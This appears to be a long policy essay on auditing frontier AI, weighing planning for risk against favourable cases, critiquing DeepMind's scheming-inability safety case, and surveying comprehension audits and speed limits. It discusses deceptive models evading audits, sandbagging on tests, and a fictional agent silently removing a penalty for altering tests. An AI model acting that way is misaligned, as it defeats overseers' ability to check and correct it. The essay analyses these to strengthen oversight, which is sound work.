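Two California bills introduced in 2025 deal with outside auditing of AI, but neither, as introduced, would require developers to undergo an audit. SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it, would have the state designate private organisations to certify developers. Certification would be voluntary, and certified developers would gain some protection against lawsuits over harm caused by their models. AB 1405, introduced by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would require AI auditors to enrol with the state from 2027 and give people a way to report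 auditors' misconduct.

The European Commission has stronger powers over providers of general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce these providers' duties under the AI Act. If a provider's documents are not enough, or if the Commission suspects a serious risk across the EU, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model, including source code. A provider that breaks the rules or refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require a provider to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market.

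The Commission decides when to use these powers, so a provider could go for years without an inspection. But the Commission doesn't need the provider's permission, and the provider doesn't choose the experts. The embedded arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI go deeper into the companies' daily work, but they exist only because the companies agreed to them.

### Licensed private auditors and credit ratings

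SB 813 follows an idea that Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed in 2023. Under their proposal, the government decides what level of safety it wants and licenses private organisations to check whether developers achieve it. Fathom, a non-profit, promotes a similar scheme in which a certified developer receives partial protection from liability. A licensed organisation that fails to secure the required results can lose its licence.

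The attraction is that elected governments would decide how much risk is acceptable, while specialists would work out how to measure it. Private organisations can often hire faster and pay more than governments, and they would compete to develop better tests. In Hadfield and Clark's version, they could also impose meaningful penalties on developers. Andrew Freedman, who leads Fathom, argues that the separation would protect the facts from political pressure.

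In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl compares the scheme to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled loans into packages and paid agencies to rate them. If an agency refused to give a package the top rating, the bank could go to a more compliant competitor. The agencies had government recognition too, but a strict agency would have lost business immediately. Penalties for lax ratings came years later and never threatened the agencies' survival.

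He thinks AI auditors would face the same pressure. They would do the minimum the government required and compete on speed and cost. Customers might not correct this, because much of the harm from an AI system could fall on people who never bought it. Someone who buys a building, by contrast, wants strict fire inspections because a fire would destroy her own property.

This is a strong objection to letting developers choose their auditors, but a weaker one to private auditors in general, because a regulator could assign them and pay them from a levy on the industry. Scholl argues that random assignment would remove the competition that is supposed to improve the tests. It would remove competition for clients, but a government could still pay for better tests directly, or give more assignments to the auditors who find planted faults most often. He is right, though, that a scheme with neither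 free choice nor assignment by merit would give auditors little reason to improve.

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, studied nine auditing regimes, including those for aircraft and nuclear security, and recommended dividing the work between public bodies and private firms. Public bodies would take a direct part in the most safety-critical tests of models, particularly those that require access to the models' inner workings. Private firms, under public supervision, would audit governance and security and run tests without that access. In the regimes studied, governments tended to be more involved where harm to outsiders could be severe and the information was sensitive, and both conditions apply here. The study did not measure how well the regimes worked, so it is mainly evidence of common practice.

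### Whether there are enough auditors

Freedman told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. METR's assessment of Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks. About six people working full-time could repeat it twice a year at each of the five companies in the White House accord best known for their own frontier models. The assessment covered only one main question, though, and an AAL-2 audit covers far more.

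In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory. Employee-level access gives the team as much to read as an employee has, and he expects them to spend most of their time keeping up. Large banks, which Anthropic uses as a comparison, have bigger teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure. Krell's firm sells security services, but his point about volume is hard to dispute after what METR's three investigators faced at OpenAI in the summer.

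Governments would need many more staff for AI audits. Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body in a jurisdiction as large as the EU or the United States might need hundreds, though they call this a rough first approximation.

Money may not be the main constraint. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. That is at least $400 million a year in total, enough for 800 people at $500,000 each, including computing. But this money comes from a company under evaluation and a firm that does business with it. If most new auditors train and work under such arrangements, the number of auditors could grow quickly with little increase in the number who are independent.

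Having more auditors would not solve the problem of late access either. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a group that studies AI capabilities, says that evaluators often have only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release. A law could fix this fairly easily by setting a minimum period, whereas it takes years to train someone to recognise a subtle fault in a training run.

Automated auditors can help a limited staff do more, as they did for METR, which used most of its free tokens from Anthropic to analyse data. But this makes auditors dependent on AI companies for computing too. OpenAI supplied the computing for the summer investigation, and a small non-profit could not easily have paid for it. An independent auditor therefore needs a budget for computing as well as salaries, and preferably a model not built by the company it audits.

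## Planning for favourable scenarios and planning for risk

Because auditors are scarce, someone has to decide how much checking an AI system gets, usually before anyone knows how much it needs. Planning for favourable scenarios means choosing actions for the case where systems are largely trustworthy and safeguards work, while planning for risk means choosing actions that limit harm if systems are untrustworthy or safeguards fail.

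In the river district, a council planning for the favourable case might train officials to use the flood adviser well and connect it to more river gauges. A council planning for risk might pay for an audit and keep two engineers who can draft a plan by hand. Most councils would do some of both, but would have to fund it all from one budget.

### Plans and beliefs

Expecting a good or bad outcome does not settle which kind of plan to make. An optimist can sensibly buy fire insurance, and a pessimist can sensibly plan for a favourable scenario, because it may be the only one in which her plan makes a difference. For example, a councillor might think that an AI adviser is probably too deceptive for any affordable audit to expose. She could still pay for an audit in case the adviser is merely careless, since an audit would then help.

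Buck Shlegeris, in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), gives this argument a mathematical form. He supposes that the chance of avoiding disaster follows an S-shaped curve:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − progress))

Here "progress" is the amount of useful safety work done, and "difficulty" is how much the problem requires. Extra work matters most when success and failure are about equally likely. The amount of work that would raise a 50% chance of success to 52.5% would raise a 1% chance only to 1.1%, and a 99% chance only to 99.1%. People who think disaster is unlikely should therefore work on scenarios that are worse than they expect, and people who think it is likely should work on scenarios that are better than they expect.

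The curve is an assumption, and real progress may come in jumps. The argument also concerns only where to put extra effort. Shlegeris credits Mary Phuong, a researcher at Google DeepMind, with separating the question of when to believe that things will go badly from the question of when to concentrate on the cases in which they do. People often confuse the two, and someone who spends years preparing for the favourable case may come to think of it as the likely one.

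### Three ways to choose

Planners can start from a good outcome and work back to what would have to happen first. Convergence Analysis, an AI strategy research group, calls a description of a route to a good outcome a "theory of victory" and a description of a route to catastrophe a "threat model". It suggests that theories of victory may be more useful, because it is easier to design a strategy to reach one outcome than to avoid many.

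A theory of victory should also be plausible, guide action and keep reducing the risk over time. A plan that held the chance of catastrophe at 1% a year would leave a 63% chance of catastrophe within a century. Convergence Analysis reviews six good outcomes sketched by Marius Hobbhahn and colleagues, and notes that such scenarios differ in how much they guide action. People can work towards strong international regulation, but they can't make the technical problem turn out to be easy.

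A planner can instead list the scenarios, estimate how likely each one is and choose the action with the lowest expected loss. This method uses the most information, but the probabilities may be poor. Convergence Analysis points out that AI experts disagree widely and give different answers when the wording of a question changes. Forecasters in a 2019 tournament on AI progress only narrowly beat chance. The number of scenarios also grows quickly with the number of uncertain features. One group of researchers listed 14 such features, and their possible values combined into more than 15 million scenarios.

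The remaining method is to choose the plan whose worst result is least bad, however unlikely that result is. A commenter on *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* observes that the worst case is the second-simplest assumption to reason with, after the assumption that the problem never comes up. This may explain some of the appeal of both extremes, since neither requires anyone to estimate a probability. ("Worst-case" can also describe a goal. *An introduction to worst-case AI safety* uses it for work on preventing particularly bad outcomes, which a planner could pursue by any of these methods.)

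### A light audit or a heavy one

The choice of method can decide how much auditing the council buys. Suppose a light audit of the flood adviser costs 1 unit and catches 10% of untrustworthy systems, while a heavy audit costs 10 and catches 70%. If an untrustworthy adviser gets through, it costs the district 1,000. Catching one costs nothing further, and neither audit raises false alarms. If p is the chance that the adviser is untrustworthy, the expected costs are

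light audit = 1 + (p × 0.9 × 1,000) = 1 + 900p

heavy audit = 10 + (p × 0.3 × 1,000) = 10 + 300p

| Chance that the adviser is untrustworthy | Expected cost with the light audit | Expected cost with the heavy audit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 10 |
| 1% | 10 | 13 |
| 1.5% | 14.5 | 14.5 |
| 10% | 91 | 40 |
| 100% | 901 | 310 |

The heavy audit is better when p exceeds 1.5%. A council that assumes the favourable case sets p at zero, so it always chooses the light audit, even if every expert it consults puts the chance at 10%. If the council instead guards against the worst case, it considers only the bottom row and always chooses the heavy audit, even if the true chance is one in a million.

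The threshold depends on the stakes. The heavy audit costs 9 units more and catches an extra 60% of untrustworthy systems, so

threshold = 9 ÷ (0.6 × loss from a missed system)

If missing an untrustworthy adviser cost 100, the heavy audit would be worth buying only if the council thought there was at least a 15% chance that the adviser was untrustworthy. If it cost 10,000, a 0.15% chance would be enough. If it cost less than 15, the heavy audit would not be worth buying even if the adviser was certain to be untrustworthy.

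The council could also choose to have no audit, at an expected cost of 1,000p. With these invented numbers, the light audit is the cheapest of the three options only when p is between 1% and 1.5%. Below that range, having no audit is cheaper, and above it the light audit is too weak. A real organisation that buys a cheap audit of a high-stakes system should ask whether its audit is also the best choice only within a narrow range of probabilities.

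The threshold also depends on the catch rates. If the heavy audit catches 70% of planted faults but only 20% of natural ones, and the light audit still catches 10%, the threshold rises from 1.5% to 9%. Poor detection therefore weakens the case for spending more on audits, but not on other protection.

### When to assume the worst

The example treats the catch rate as fixed, which is reasonable if faults are accidents but less so if the adviser is trying to avoid detection. A deceptive adviser that knew what the auditor looked for could behave well in every situation she tested and badly in the rest, so a catch rate of 70% might fall almost to zero.

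Shlegeris thinks worst-case assumptions are right when something capable is working against the planner. If ten clever people search an untrustworthy AI system's proposals for hidden dangers, the system will probably find a danger they miss. Here he agrees with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long advocated treating AI safety as a security problem. Both reject the argument that things will probably be fine because only a small share of a system's possible actions would be disastrous.

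But Shlegeris does not extend this to the training process, which is not designed to produce a dangerous system. If half of the systems that training might produce are safe, there is a 50% chance of getting a safe one. He says he confused the two cases until shortly before writing the essay.

For the council, this means estimating honestly how likely the adviser is to be deceptive, while assuming that a deceptive adviser would find any gap in the audit. A more extensive audit with the same gaps may then add little protection. It would be safer to limit what the adviser can do without permission.

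Shlegeris lists other reasons to consider bad cases, some of which apply even when those cases are unlikely. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, because a method that works under that assumption also works when nobody is listening. Many unlikely failures can also add up. If a hundred independent dangers each have a 0.1% chance of occurring, the chance that at least one occurs is almost 10%.

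None of these reasons requires believing that disaster is likely, but Yudkowsky and Nate Soares do believe it. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, and they call for an international halt. Because they expect the worst case, evidence that disaster is unlikely would weaken their position much more than it would weaken a cryptographer's case for caution.

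### Anthropic's portfolio

Few AI developers have publicly explained how they plan under this kind of uncertainty. One exception is Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), which describes three scenarios that differ in how hard it is to make advanced AI safe, and a different role for the company in each.

| Scenario | Difficulty of making advanced AI safe | Anthropic's intended role |
|---|---|---|
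| Optimistic | Existing methods are largely sufficient | Speed up beneficial uses and reduce misuse and social disruption |
| Intermediate | Success needs a large scientific effort | Find the dangers, develop safer training methods and spread them |
| Pessimistic | Nobody can control systems much more capable than people | Gather evidence of this and raise the alarm |

Anthropic calls this a portfolio approach. It aims mainly at the intermediate scenarios, where it expects safety research to make the most difference, a view similar to Shlegeris's argument about the middle of the curve. The same work can be useful in more than one scenario. If a better test for deception finds nothing, it may help show that a system is safe, and if safety methods keep failing the test, Anthropic has evidence for stopping.

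The essay also says that signs of a pessimistic scenario may be sudden and hard to spot, so Anthropic should always act on the assumption that it may be in one until it has sufficient evidence that it isn't. This rule is weaker than assuming the worst. In the audit example, the council could not set p at zero, but it would not have to set p at 100%.

It is hard to know what evidence would be sufficient. Anthropic warns that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. A model that passes even very hard tests might be safe, or it might be good at appearing safe. If both kinds of model are equally likely to pass, a pass does not change the odds that the model is safe. In 2023 Anthropic thought that telling them apart would be nearly impossible without examining the model's inner workings, and very difficult even then. So by its own account,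 nobody yet knew how to meet the condition for relaxing the rule.

The rule is also hard to reconcile with the company's business. Anthropic says that in a pessimistic scenario people must not develop or deploy very advanced AI, yet it has continued to develop more capable models. It argues that some dangers appear only in the most capable models, and that methods such as debate can't be tested properly on small ones. This is a reasonable argument for building some capable models for research but a weaker one for selling them, although sales help to pay for the research.

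Anthropic appears to have changed its position on the pace of AI development. The 2023 essay said that slower progress might be preferable, but that the company had to prepare for the outcomes it expected rather than those it hoped for. By September 2026, its chief executive was calling on the whole industry to slow down. More time would also help in the intermediate scenario, so this does not mean that Anthropic now believes in the pessimistic one.

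Other observers have become more hopeful about some favourable plans. According to *Have we already lost?* (2026), people once doubted strategies that depended on Anthropic having some of the world's best models. Such strategies look more plausible now that Anthropic competes with OpenAI despite having less computing power. The essay also says that improvised, experimental safety methods have worked for longer than some people expected. A planner who had dismissed these strategies as wishful thinking would have been too hasty, but the strategies could still fail.

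A plan for a favourable scenario need not depend on everything going well. Patchy checks and mediocre institutions could be enough if AI systems turn out to be only mildly untrustworthy. On that view, small improvements to ordinary safeguards are worth making even without a complete plan for success.

### Beyond avoiding catastrophe

A flood adviser could be honest, pass every audit and still give the district a mediocre plan for the next fifty years. Avoiding disaster does not by itself produce a good outcome. In *Introducing Better Futures*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) argues that the gap between the two is enormous for humanity as a whole.

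He gives an example, close to his own views, in which humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding near-term catastrophes, such as extinction or permanent disempowerment, that would make the future worth roughly nothing. If humanity avoids them, it can expect a future only 10% as good as the best feasible one. Removing all risk of catastrophe would raise the chance of that future by 20 percentage points, a gain of 2% of the best feasible value. Making the surviving future as good as possible would gain 80% × 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much.

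The ratio depends heavily on the two estimates. If S is the chance of survival and F is the expected quality of the future after survival, it equals

S × (1 − F) ÷ ((1 − S) × F)

If survival and quality are both put at 50%, the two gains are equal. A pessimist who puts survival at 5% and quality at 10% gets a ratio of about 0.5, so the gain from removing the risk of catastrophe is about twice the other. MacAskill's conclusion therefore depends on thinking survival is fairly likely, and people who share his values but expect disaster should not accept it.

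The calculation also compares complete solutions to two problems that nobody can solve completely. MacAskill considers this limit on what people can achieve the strongest objection to his view, so he claims only that the two kinds of work deserve roughly similar priority.

William MacAskill proposes that, instead of choosing an ideal future now, people aim for "viatopia", a state in which society can guide itself towards the best outcomes, whatever they turn out to be. He suggests that many moral views could flourish in such a state, and that people would make major decisions thoughtfully and keep many futures open. This favourable scenario has unusually modest requirements, and it gives a reason to preserve independent human judgement even if AI systems prove trustworthy.

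### An assumption in DeepMind's safety case

A document meant to establish that a system is safe can still depend on a favourable assumption. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. The argument ran roughly as follows:

1. Ordinary oversight at work stops all but the most skilled people from causing severe harm.
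2. AI systems will be under oversight at least as good as that of employees.
3. A scheming model would therefore need to match the most skilled people at concealment. It would also need a basic awareness of its own situation.
4. In tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro did not show these abilities.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined this argument from outside the company in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six people spent about a day a week on it for three months, with little contact with DeepMind. They set out to show that the system was not safe to use, to counter the natural wish of those who wrote the safety case to confirm it.

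The reviewers found that DeepMind presented little evidence for the first two steps. It labelled the support for the first step "threat modelling and examples", but they found neither in the paper. The closest they found was a short paragraph in which DeepMind said that oversight of employees had historically been sufficient.

The reviewers offered two counterexamples in which large losses occurred without anyone having to hide anything. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused an estimated $2 billion or more in losses in the United Kingdom alone. In 2012, an error in new software led the trading firm Knight Capital to send more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lose over $460 million.

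These examples are weaker than they first appear. Both were accidents, but DeepMind's argument was about scheming, even though its headline claim covered any harm from a misaligned model. Knight Capital's loss was also less than half the $1 billion that the reviewers had chosen as the financial threshold for severe harm. The reviewers mention more briefly Société Générale, the French bank that lost €4.9 billion in 2008 after a trader hid unauthorised positions from his managers. This is the most relevant example because the trader deliberately evaded oversight, though one could argue that he was unusually skilled at this.

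The challenge to the second step is stronger. AI systems can work faster than employees and produce more than people can review. Many copies can make the same mistake at once, and companies have a commercial reason to supervise them less. DeepMind itself had listed several of these problems but not resolved them. In one of its tests, models swayed people's decisions without detection 35–56% of the time.

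Bodkin and colleagues' code-review data suggest that the assumption may hold for some AI work and fail for the rest, since people reviewed far fewer of the changes from the busiest accounts. A company with thousands of agents may have much more work for which the assumption fails.

Barrett and colleagues say their counterarguments show only that DeepMind had not established its conclusion, so the review does not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on the model's release or had written it as research. They held it to the stricter standard, which is fair for a release decision but harsh for an exploratory paper. DeepMind set out its published argument in steps, which made it possible for outsiders to find the weak step.

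### When several safeguards count as one

Two findings support DeepMind's argument, and both could be wrong for the same reason. A scheming model would need both concealment and awareness of its situation, so the argument holds if the model lacks either. But both findings came from tests of the model's behaviour, and a model that deliberately did badly on those tests could appear to lack both abilities.

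Barrett and colleagues also counted the eleven tests of situational awareness as only about three distinct tests, because nine of them all checked whether the model would notice that it had to change a configuration file to finish its task.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) explains why it matters whether safeguards fail independently. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time, independently, all ten fail together once in 10 billion times. If they always fail in the same circumstances, all ten fail together 10% of the time, and the last nine add no protection.

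Most real sets of safeguards are probably somewhere in between. Suppose each safeguard still fails 10% of the time, but there is a 1% chance of a condition that makes them all fail, such as a model that recognises every test. Otherwise, they fail independently.

| Number of safeguards | All fail, if independent | All fail, with a 1% shared cause | All fail, if they always fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
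| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 10% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 1.0% | 10% |

When safeguards can fail from a shared cause, adding a second helps a great deal, a third helps a little, and the next seven add almost no protection. A developer that already has three would do better to look for that cause than to add a fourth.

Dung and Mai compared seven methods of making AI safe against seven conditions under which they might fail. They concluded that methods that need few resources and are easy to add to current training, such as learning from human or AI feedback, share almost all their weaknesses. For example, they all assume that judging work is substantially easier than doing it. Methods that depart further from current practice share fewer weaknesses with them but need more resources.

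The researchers suggest combining debate with representation engineering, which alters the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Debate might expose a deceptive model but would fail if the debaters colluded. Representation engineering does not depend on a second model, but a deceptive model might fool it. Both could fail if a model behaved well in training and differently elsewhere. The comparison is based on the researchers' own judgements, which they call exploratory, so it is more useful as a list of things to test than as a measurement.

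Developers can test directly whether two safeguards fail independently. Suppose they plant 200 faults and each safeguard misses 20. If the failures were independent, the second would miss about two of the 20 that got past the first. If it misses 14 of them, the pair lets through 7% of the faults instead of 1%. The safeguards are independent only to the extent that the second works as well on the faults the first missed as on the rest. It might work less well on them if the safeguards are AI models that share errors, or if human overseers rely on an AI summary.

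### How each kind of planning goes wrong

Planning for favourable scenarios tends to go wrong by assuming away the case that matters. The assumption often begins as a reasonable simplification, such as treating an AI agent like an employee, and people stop noticing it once other decisions depend on it. The council can reduce this danger by writing down its plan's assumptions and testing them. For example, if the plan depends on officials rejecting bad advice, the council can slip a few bad recommendations into their work and count how many they approve. It should decide beforehand what result would make it change the plan.

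Planning for risk can cost more than it saves. Suppose the council's heavy audit also wrongly rejects 5% of trustworthy advisers, and each wrong rejection costs the district 200 in worse flood warnings. The heavy audit would then be worth buying only if the chance of an untrustworthy adviser exceeded about 3.1%, instead of 1.5%. Such losses are easy to overlook because nobody investigates the flood warnings that a rejected adviser would have given.

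A careful plan may also fail because nobody adopts it. Dung and Mai use the term "safety tax" for the added expense or lost performance that comes with a safeguard. They note that nobody could cause a catastrophe with the AI systems of 2010, but that a proposal to build nothing better would fail because newer systems are so valuable. They suggest that publicly funded projects could pay for expensive methods that competing companies would avoid.

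The audit example shows how much adoption matters. If every developer accepts the light audit, it catches 10% of untrustworthy systems. If only one developer in ten accepts the heavy audit and the rest are not audited, it catches 7%. The heavy audit catches more than the light one only if more than one developer in seven accepts it, assuming that the developers who accept are typical. If those with the most to hide are the most likely to refuse, it will catch fewer.

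## What to do when checking falls behind

A council that buys the heavier audit can still receive more work than its auditors can check. In the earlier example, three engineers could check 60 flood plans a month, while the region's AI advisers drafted 600. The district could order fewer plans or use only the ones that had been checked. Or it could use all 600 and rely on advisers whose work nobody can fully check.

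The district could limit the work without giving up most of it. It could ask for plans that are easier to check, or use unchecked plans only where mistakes would be easy to undo. *Keep The Future Human*, an essay against building superintelligence, recommends combining smaller AI components with ordinary software into systems that people can monitor and understand.

Suppose a sound plan brings the district 1 unit of benefit and a faulty one does 100 units of harm. Using the 540 unchecked plans then benefits the district only if fewer than about one in a hundred is faulty. A council planning for the favourable case assumes that faults are rare and sees leaving the plans unused as a waste, while one planning for risk compares the 540 units it would forgo at most with the 54,000 units of harm if all the plans shared a fault.

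Limits are also easier to reverse than reliance on unchecked plans. The district can start using unchecked plans next year, but if its engineers leave for lack of work, it can't quickly go back to checking. Planning for things to go wrong therefore favours limits, while planning for things to go well tends to favour reliance. But villages waiting for a plan stay unprotected, so a limit can do harm too.

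### One training recipe under audit

Comprehension audits apply the first response to AI research. Bodkin and colleagues propose that a laboratory may use as much AI as it likes, provided that the people responsible understand the result. Suppose AI agents at a laboratory run 400 experiments and revise the training recipe for its next model, including the data mix and the program that scores the model's answers. Four people direct and approve the work.

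The whole revision counts as one "contribution", however many agents and code changes it involved. Auditors can't examine every contribution, so they choose some for their importance or novelty, some because people seem to have barely reviewed them, and some at random. They choose the revised recipe because it will affect the whole model and because, according to the records, staff seldom opened the agents' output.

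The auditors then study the code, the experiments and the record of decisions, without telling the team. They may use AI to navigate this material, but they must understand the work well enough to question people about it. If the records show that the team was closely involved, the auditors can drop the case and write a short report explaining why, unless they selected it at random.

The auditors tell the team about the examination only when they are ready to hold it, and they hold it too soon afterwards for anyone to learn the work from scratch. It might last ninety minutes. The four may use AI to find and display files, but not to analyse them or compose answers. They must explain what they understood when they approved the recipe, and say so if they learned something later.

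Between them, they must know the recipe's design and code thoroughly, including the reasons for each important change, and be familiar with the results. They don't have to explain why the new recipe made the model better at chemistry.

Suppose the team does well until an auditor asks why the scoring program no longer penalises the model for altering the tests for its own code. None of the four team members knew about the change. An agent had removed the penalty because it made some experiments crash.

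The auditors can give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. A conditional pass suits a gap in a less important part, or a gap left by an expert who recently resigned. One critical gap is enough for a failure, and this gap is critical because without the penalty the model could learn to cheat.

The team must now stop developing the recipe, and the laboratory may not release or internally use any system that depends on it. An executive becomes responsible for fixing the problem, and the halt ends once the auditors have verified the fix. The team can appeal to a review board, but the halt stays in force during the appeal. A unit that fails repeatedly loses permission to release anything and must withdraw affected releases.

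The audit exposed a dangerous change, but it might not have if one of the four had known about the change. Someone who misread the experiments as showing that the penalty was unnecessary could still have passed, because the grading rules treat errors of scientific judgement about results as a matter for advice.

### Cost, cramming, blame and competition

Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot with 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time. This is a small demand on a laboratory, but each audit would take auditors about 45 hours. A pilot of this size can detect a widespread loss of understanding. If only one contribution in a hundred would fail, however, auditors would need 230 random audits, taking more than 10,000 hours, for a 90% chance of finding a failure. Bodkin and colleagues say auditors should then rely more on warning signs than on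 random selection.

Staff might also cram for the examination. The short notice and unexpected follow-up questions are meant to prevent this, and auditors may fail a team whose answers seem rehearsed. Cramming before approving the work would do little harm, since the team would then understand what it was approving.

A more serious objection is that the audits could make scapegoats of people who never had a realistic chance of understanding what their agents did. Bodkin and colleagues reply that responsibility is collective, that the company may not punish anyone for a poor result, and that the organisation is responsible for the remedy. This protects staff and makes honest answers more likely, but it also weakens deterrence. If a team cares only about its own time and has a 2% chance of an audit, it will risk not understanding its work unless the halt would take up more than 50 times as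 much of its time as understanding the work would have. Auditing suspicious cases more often would help, because teams that neglect their work would face a much higher chance of an audit.

Competition could lead laboratories to weaken the audits. Bodkin and colleagues point to independent auditors, public reporting and the laboratories' own interest in understanding their systems as safeguards, but they concede that a legal mandate would be the strongest protection. A company is unlikely to keep a costly halt in place voluntarily when a rival is about to overtake it.

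Nobody has yet piloted the scheme, and the paper's two worked examples are fictional and were drafted by Claude Fable. The proposed pilot would last three months and impose no binding halts, so it could not show whether a company would obey one. If the pilot found few gaps, that could mean that staff understood their work or that the examination was poor at detecting gaps. To tell which, the auditors could secretly include a few people who had read only a summary of the work and see whether the examination caught them.

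### Speed limits

Other proposals limit the pace of development instead of testing what staff know. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei calls for slower development and argues that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He links the idea to *Pacing the Frontier*, a 2026 letter by employees. Employees can't impose a limit on their company, but they can refuse to do the work or tell outsiders when the company breaks a promise.

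On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei added five principles for a law. They cover risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, the pace of development, and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without people. Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması*, a Turkish report, quotes his suggestion for the speed limit, under which developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve future models' capabilities. A competent agency could extend the wait.

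Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the plan, adds that safety research is exempt. The exemption may be hard to enforce, since a better way of scoring a model's answers could improve both safety and capability.

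If every model helped to build the next, a 14-day wait would allow at most 26 generations a year, a 60-day wait six and a 90-day wait four. While a generation takes six months, a 14-day wait adds only about 8% to that time. If automation cut the six months to a week, the same wait would reduce the pace by two-thirds. The rule therefore slows development only slightly now but could slow it much more later, provided that developers can't avoid it by dividing a large improvement into many small ones.

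Fourteen days is short for an outside check. It has ten working days, half of what the AEF-1 standard suggests an independent evaluation often needs, and METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks. The wait also ends whether or not the check is finished. The proposed law would come much closer to matching the pace to audit capacity, because it allows more time and lets an agency extend it.

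Anthropic has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Digi24's *Fondatorul Anthropic vrea o lege care să limiteze capacitatea modelelor avansate* reports that the company has moved staff to safety and security work and plans to move another 100. No incident triggered the delay, and Anthropic says it will extend the delay if the safety work has not made enough progress. But Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* notes that Anthropic kept announcing more powerful models after Amodei's September essay.

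### Evidence before training

In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", since nobody can yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aircraft.

卜's Chinese-language report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes a procedure in which one colleague writes a dissent that looks for holes in the safety argument, and the training team must answer it. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If a new flaw undermines the argument, all affected runs should pause. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved to the next stage.

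One of OpenAI's rules comes close to requiring work to stop when checking falls behind. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that when a monitor flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. Having too few people to investigate is therefore a reason to stop. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers, and the rule doesn't help with anything the monitors miss.

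OpenAI also wants limits that all developers share. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree not to pass certain levels of capability until they can monitor models well enough. They would measure capability partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) points out that Pachocki did not specify the capability milestone or who would verify it.

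Eight days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limiting how far superintelligence exceeds people, and raising the limit as safety methods and human abilities improve. It is the only one of these proposals that directly limits the capability gap. Its first condition for raising the limit is monitorability, but it doesn't specify how monitorable systems must be or who would judge this.

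| Limit | Trigger | What stops | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension audit | Staff fail an examination | Work on the contribution, and use or release of systems that depend on it | The company if it adopts the scheme, or a regulator if a law requires it |
| Anthropic's waiting period | A new model advances the frontier | Its use to improve future models for 14 days | Anthropic |
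| Amodei's proposed law | A new model is much more capable | The same use for 60–90 days or longer | A government agency |
| OpenAI's safety cases | A frontier training run is due to start or continue | The run, if a reviewer objects | OpenAI's senior leaders |
| OpenAI's shared limits | Models reach an agreed capability before monitoring is good enough | Further increases in capability | Nobody yet |

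### A withdrawn promise to pause

Developers have made firmer promises before. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that the early policies it compared set conditions for halting both development and deployment if safeguards were insufficient. Anthropic pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but dropped the pledge when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

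A company's promise to pause only if it has a lead is understandable, since pausing without one might just put a less careful rival in front. But if two developers are level, neither would pause, even if both had inadequate safeguards. Separate promises can't solve this problem, but an agreement between the two developers could.

Amodei now writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That condition is much harder to meet than inadequate safeguards. Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei does not explain why he thinks safe development is possible or how he would find out if it was not.

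The companies can stop for a while, as OpenAI showed when it paused some training for two weeks in August and paused more in September. OpenAI says this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. The pauses are better evidence that a company is willing to stop than a written policy is, but they followed serious incidents, and OpenAI decided when each pause ended.

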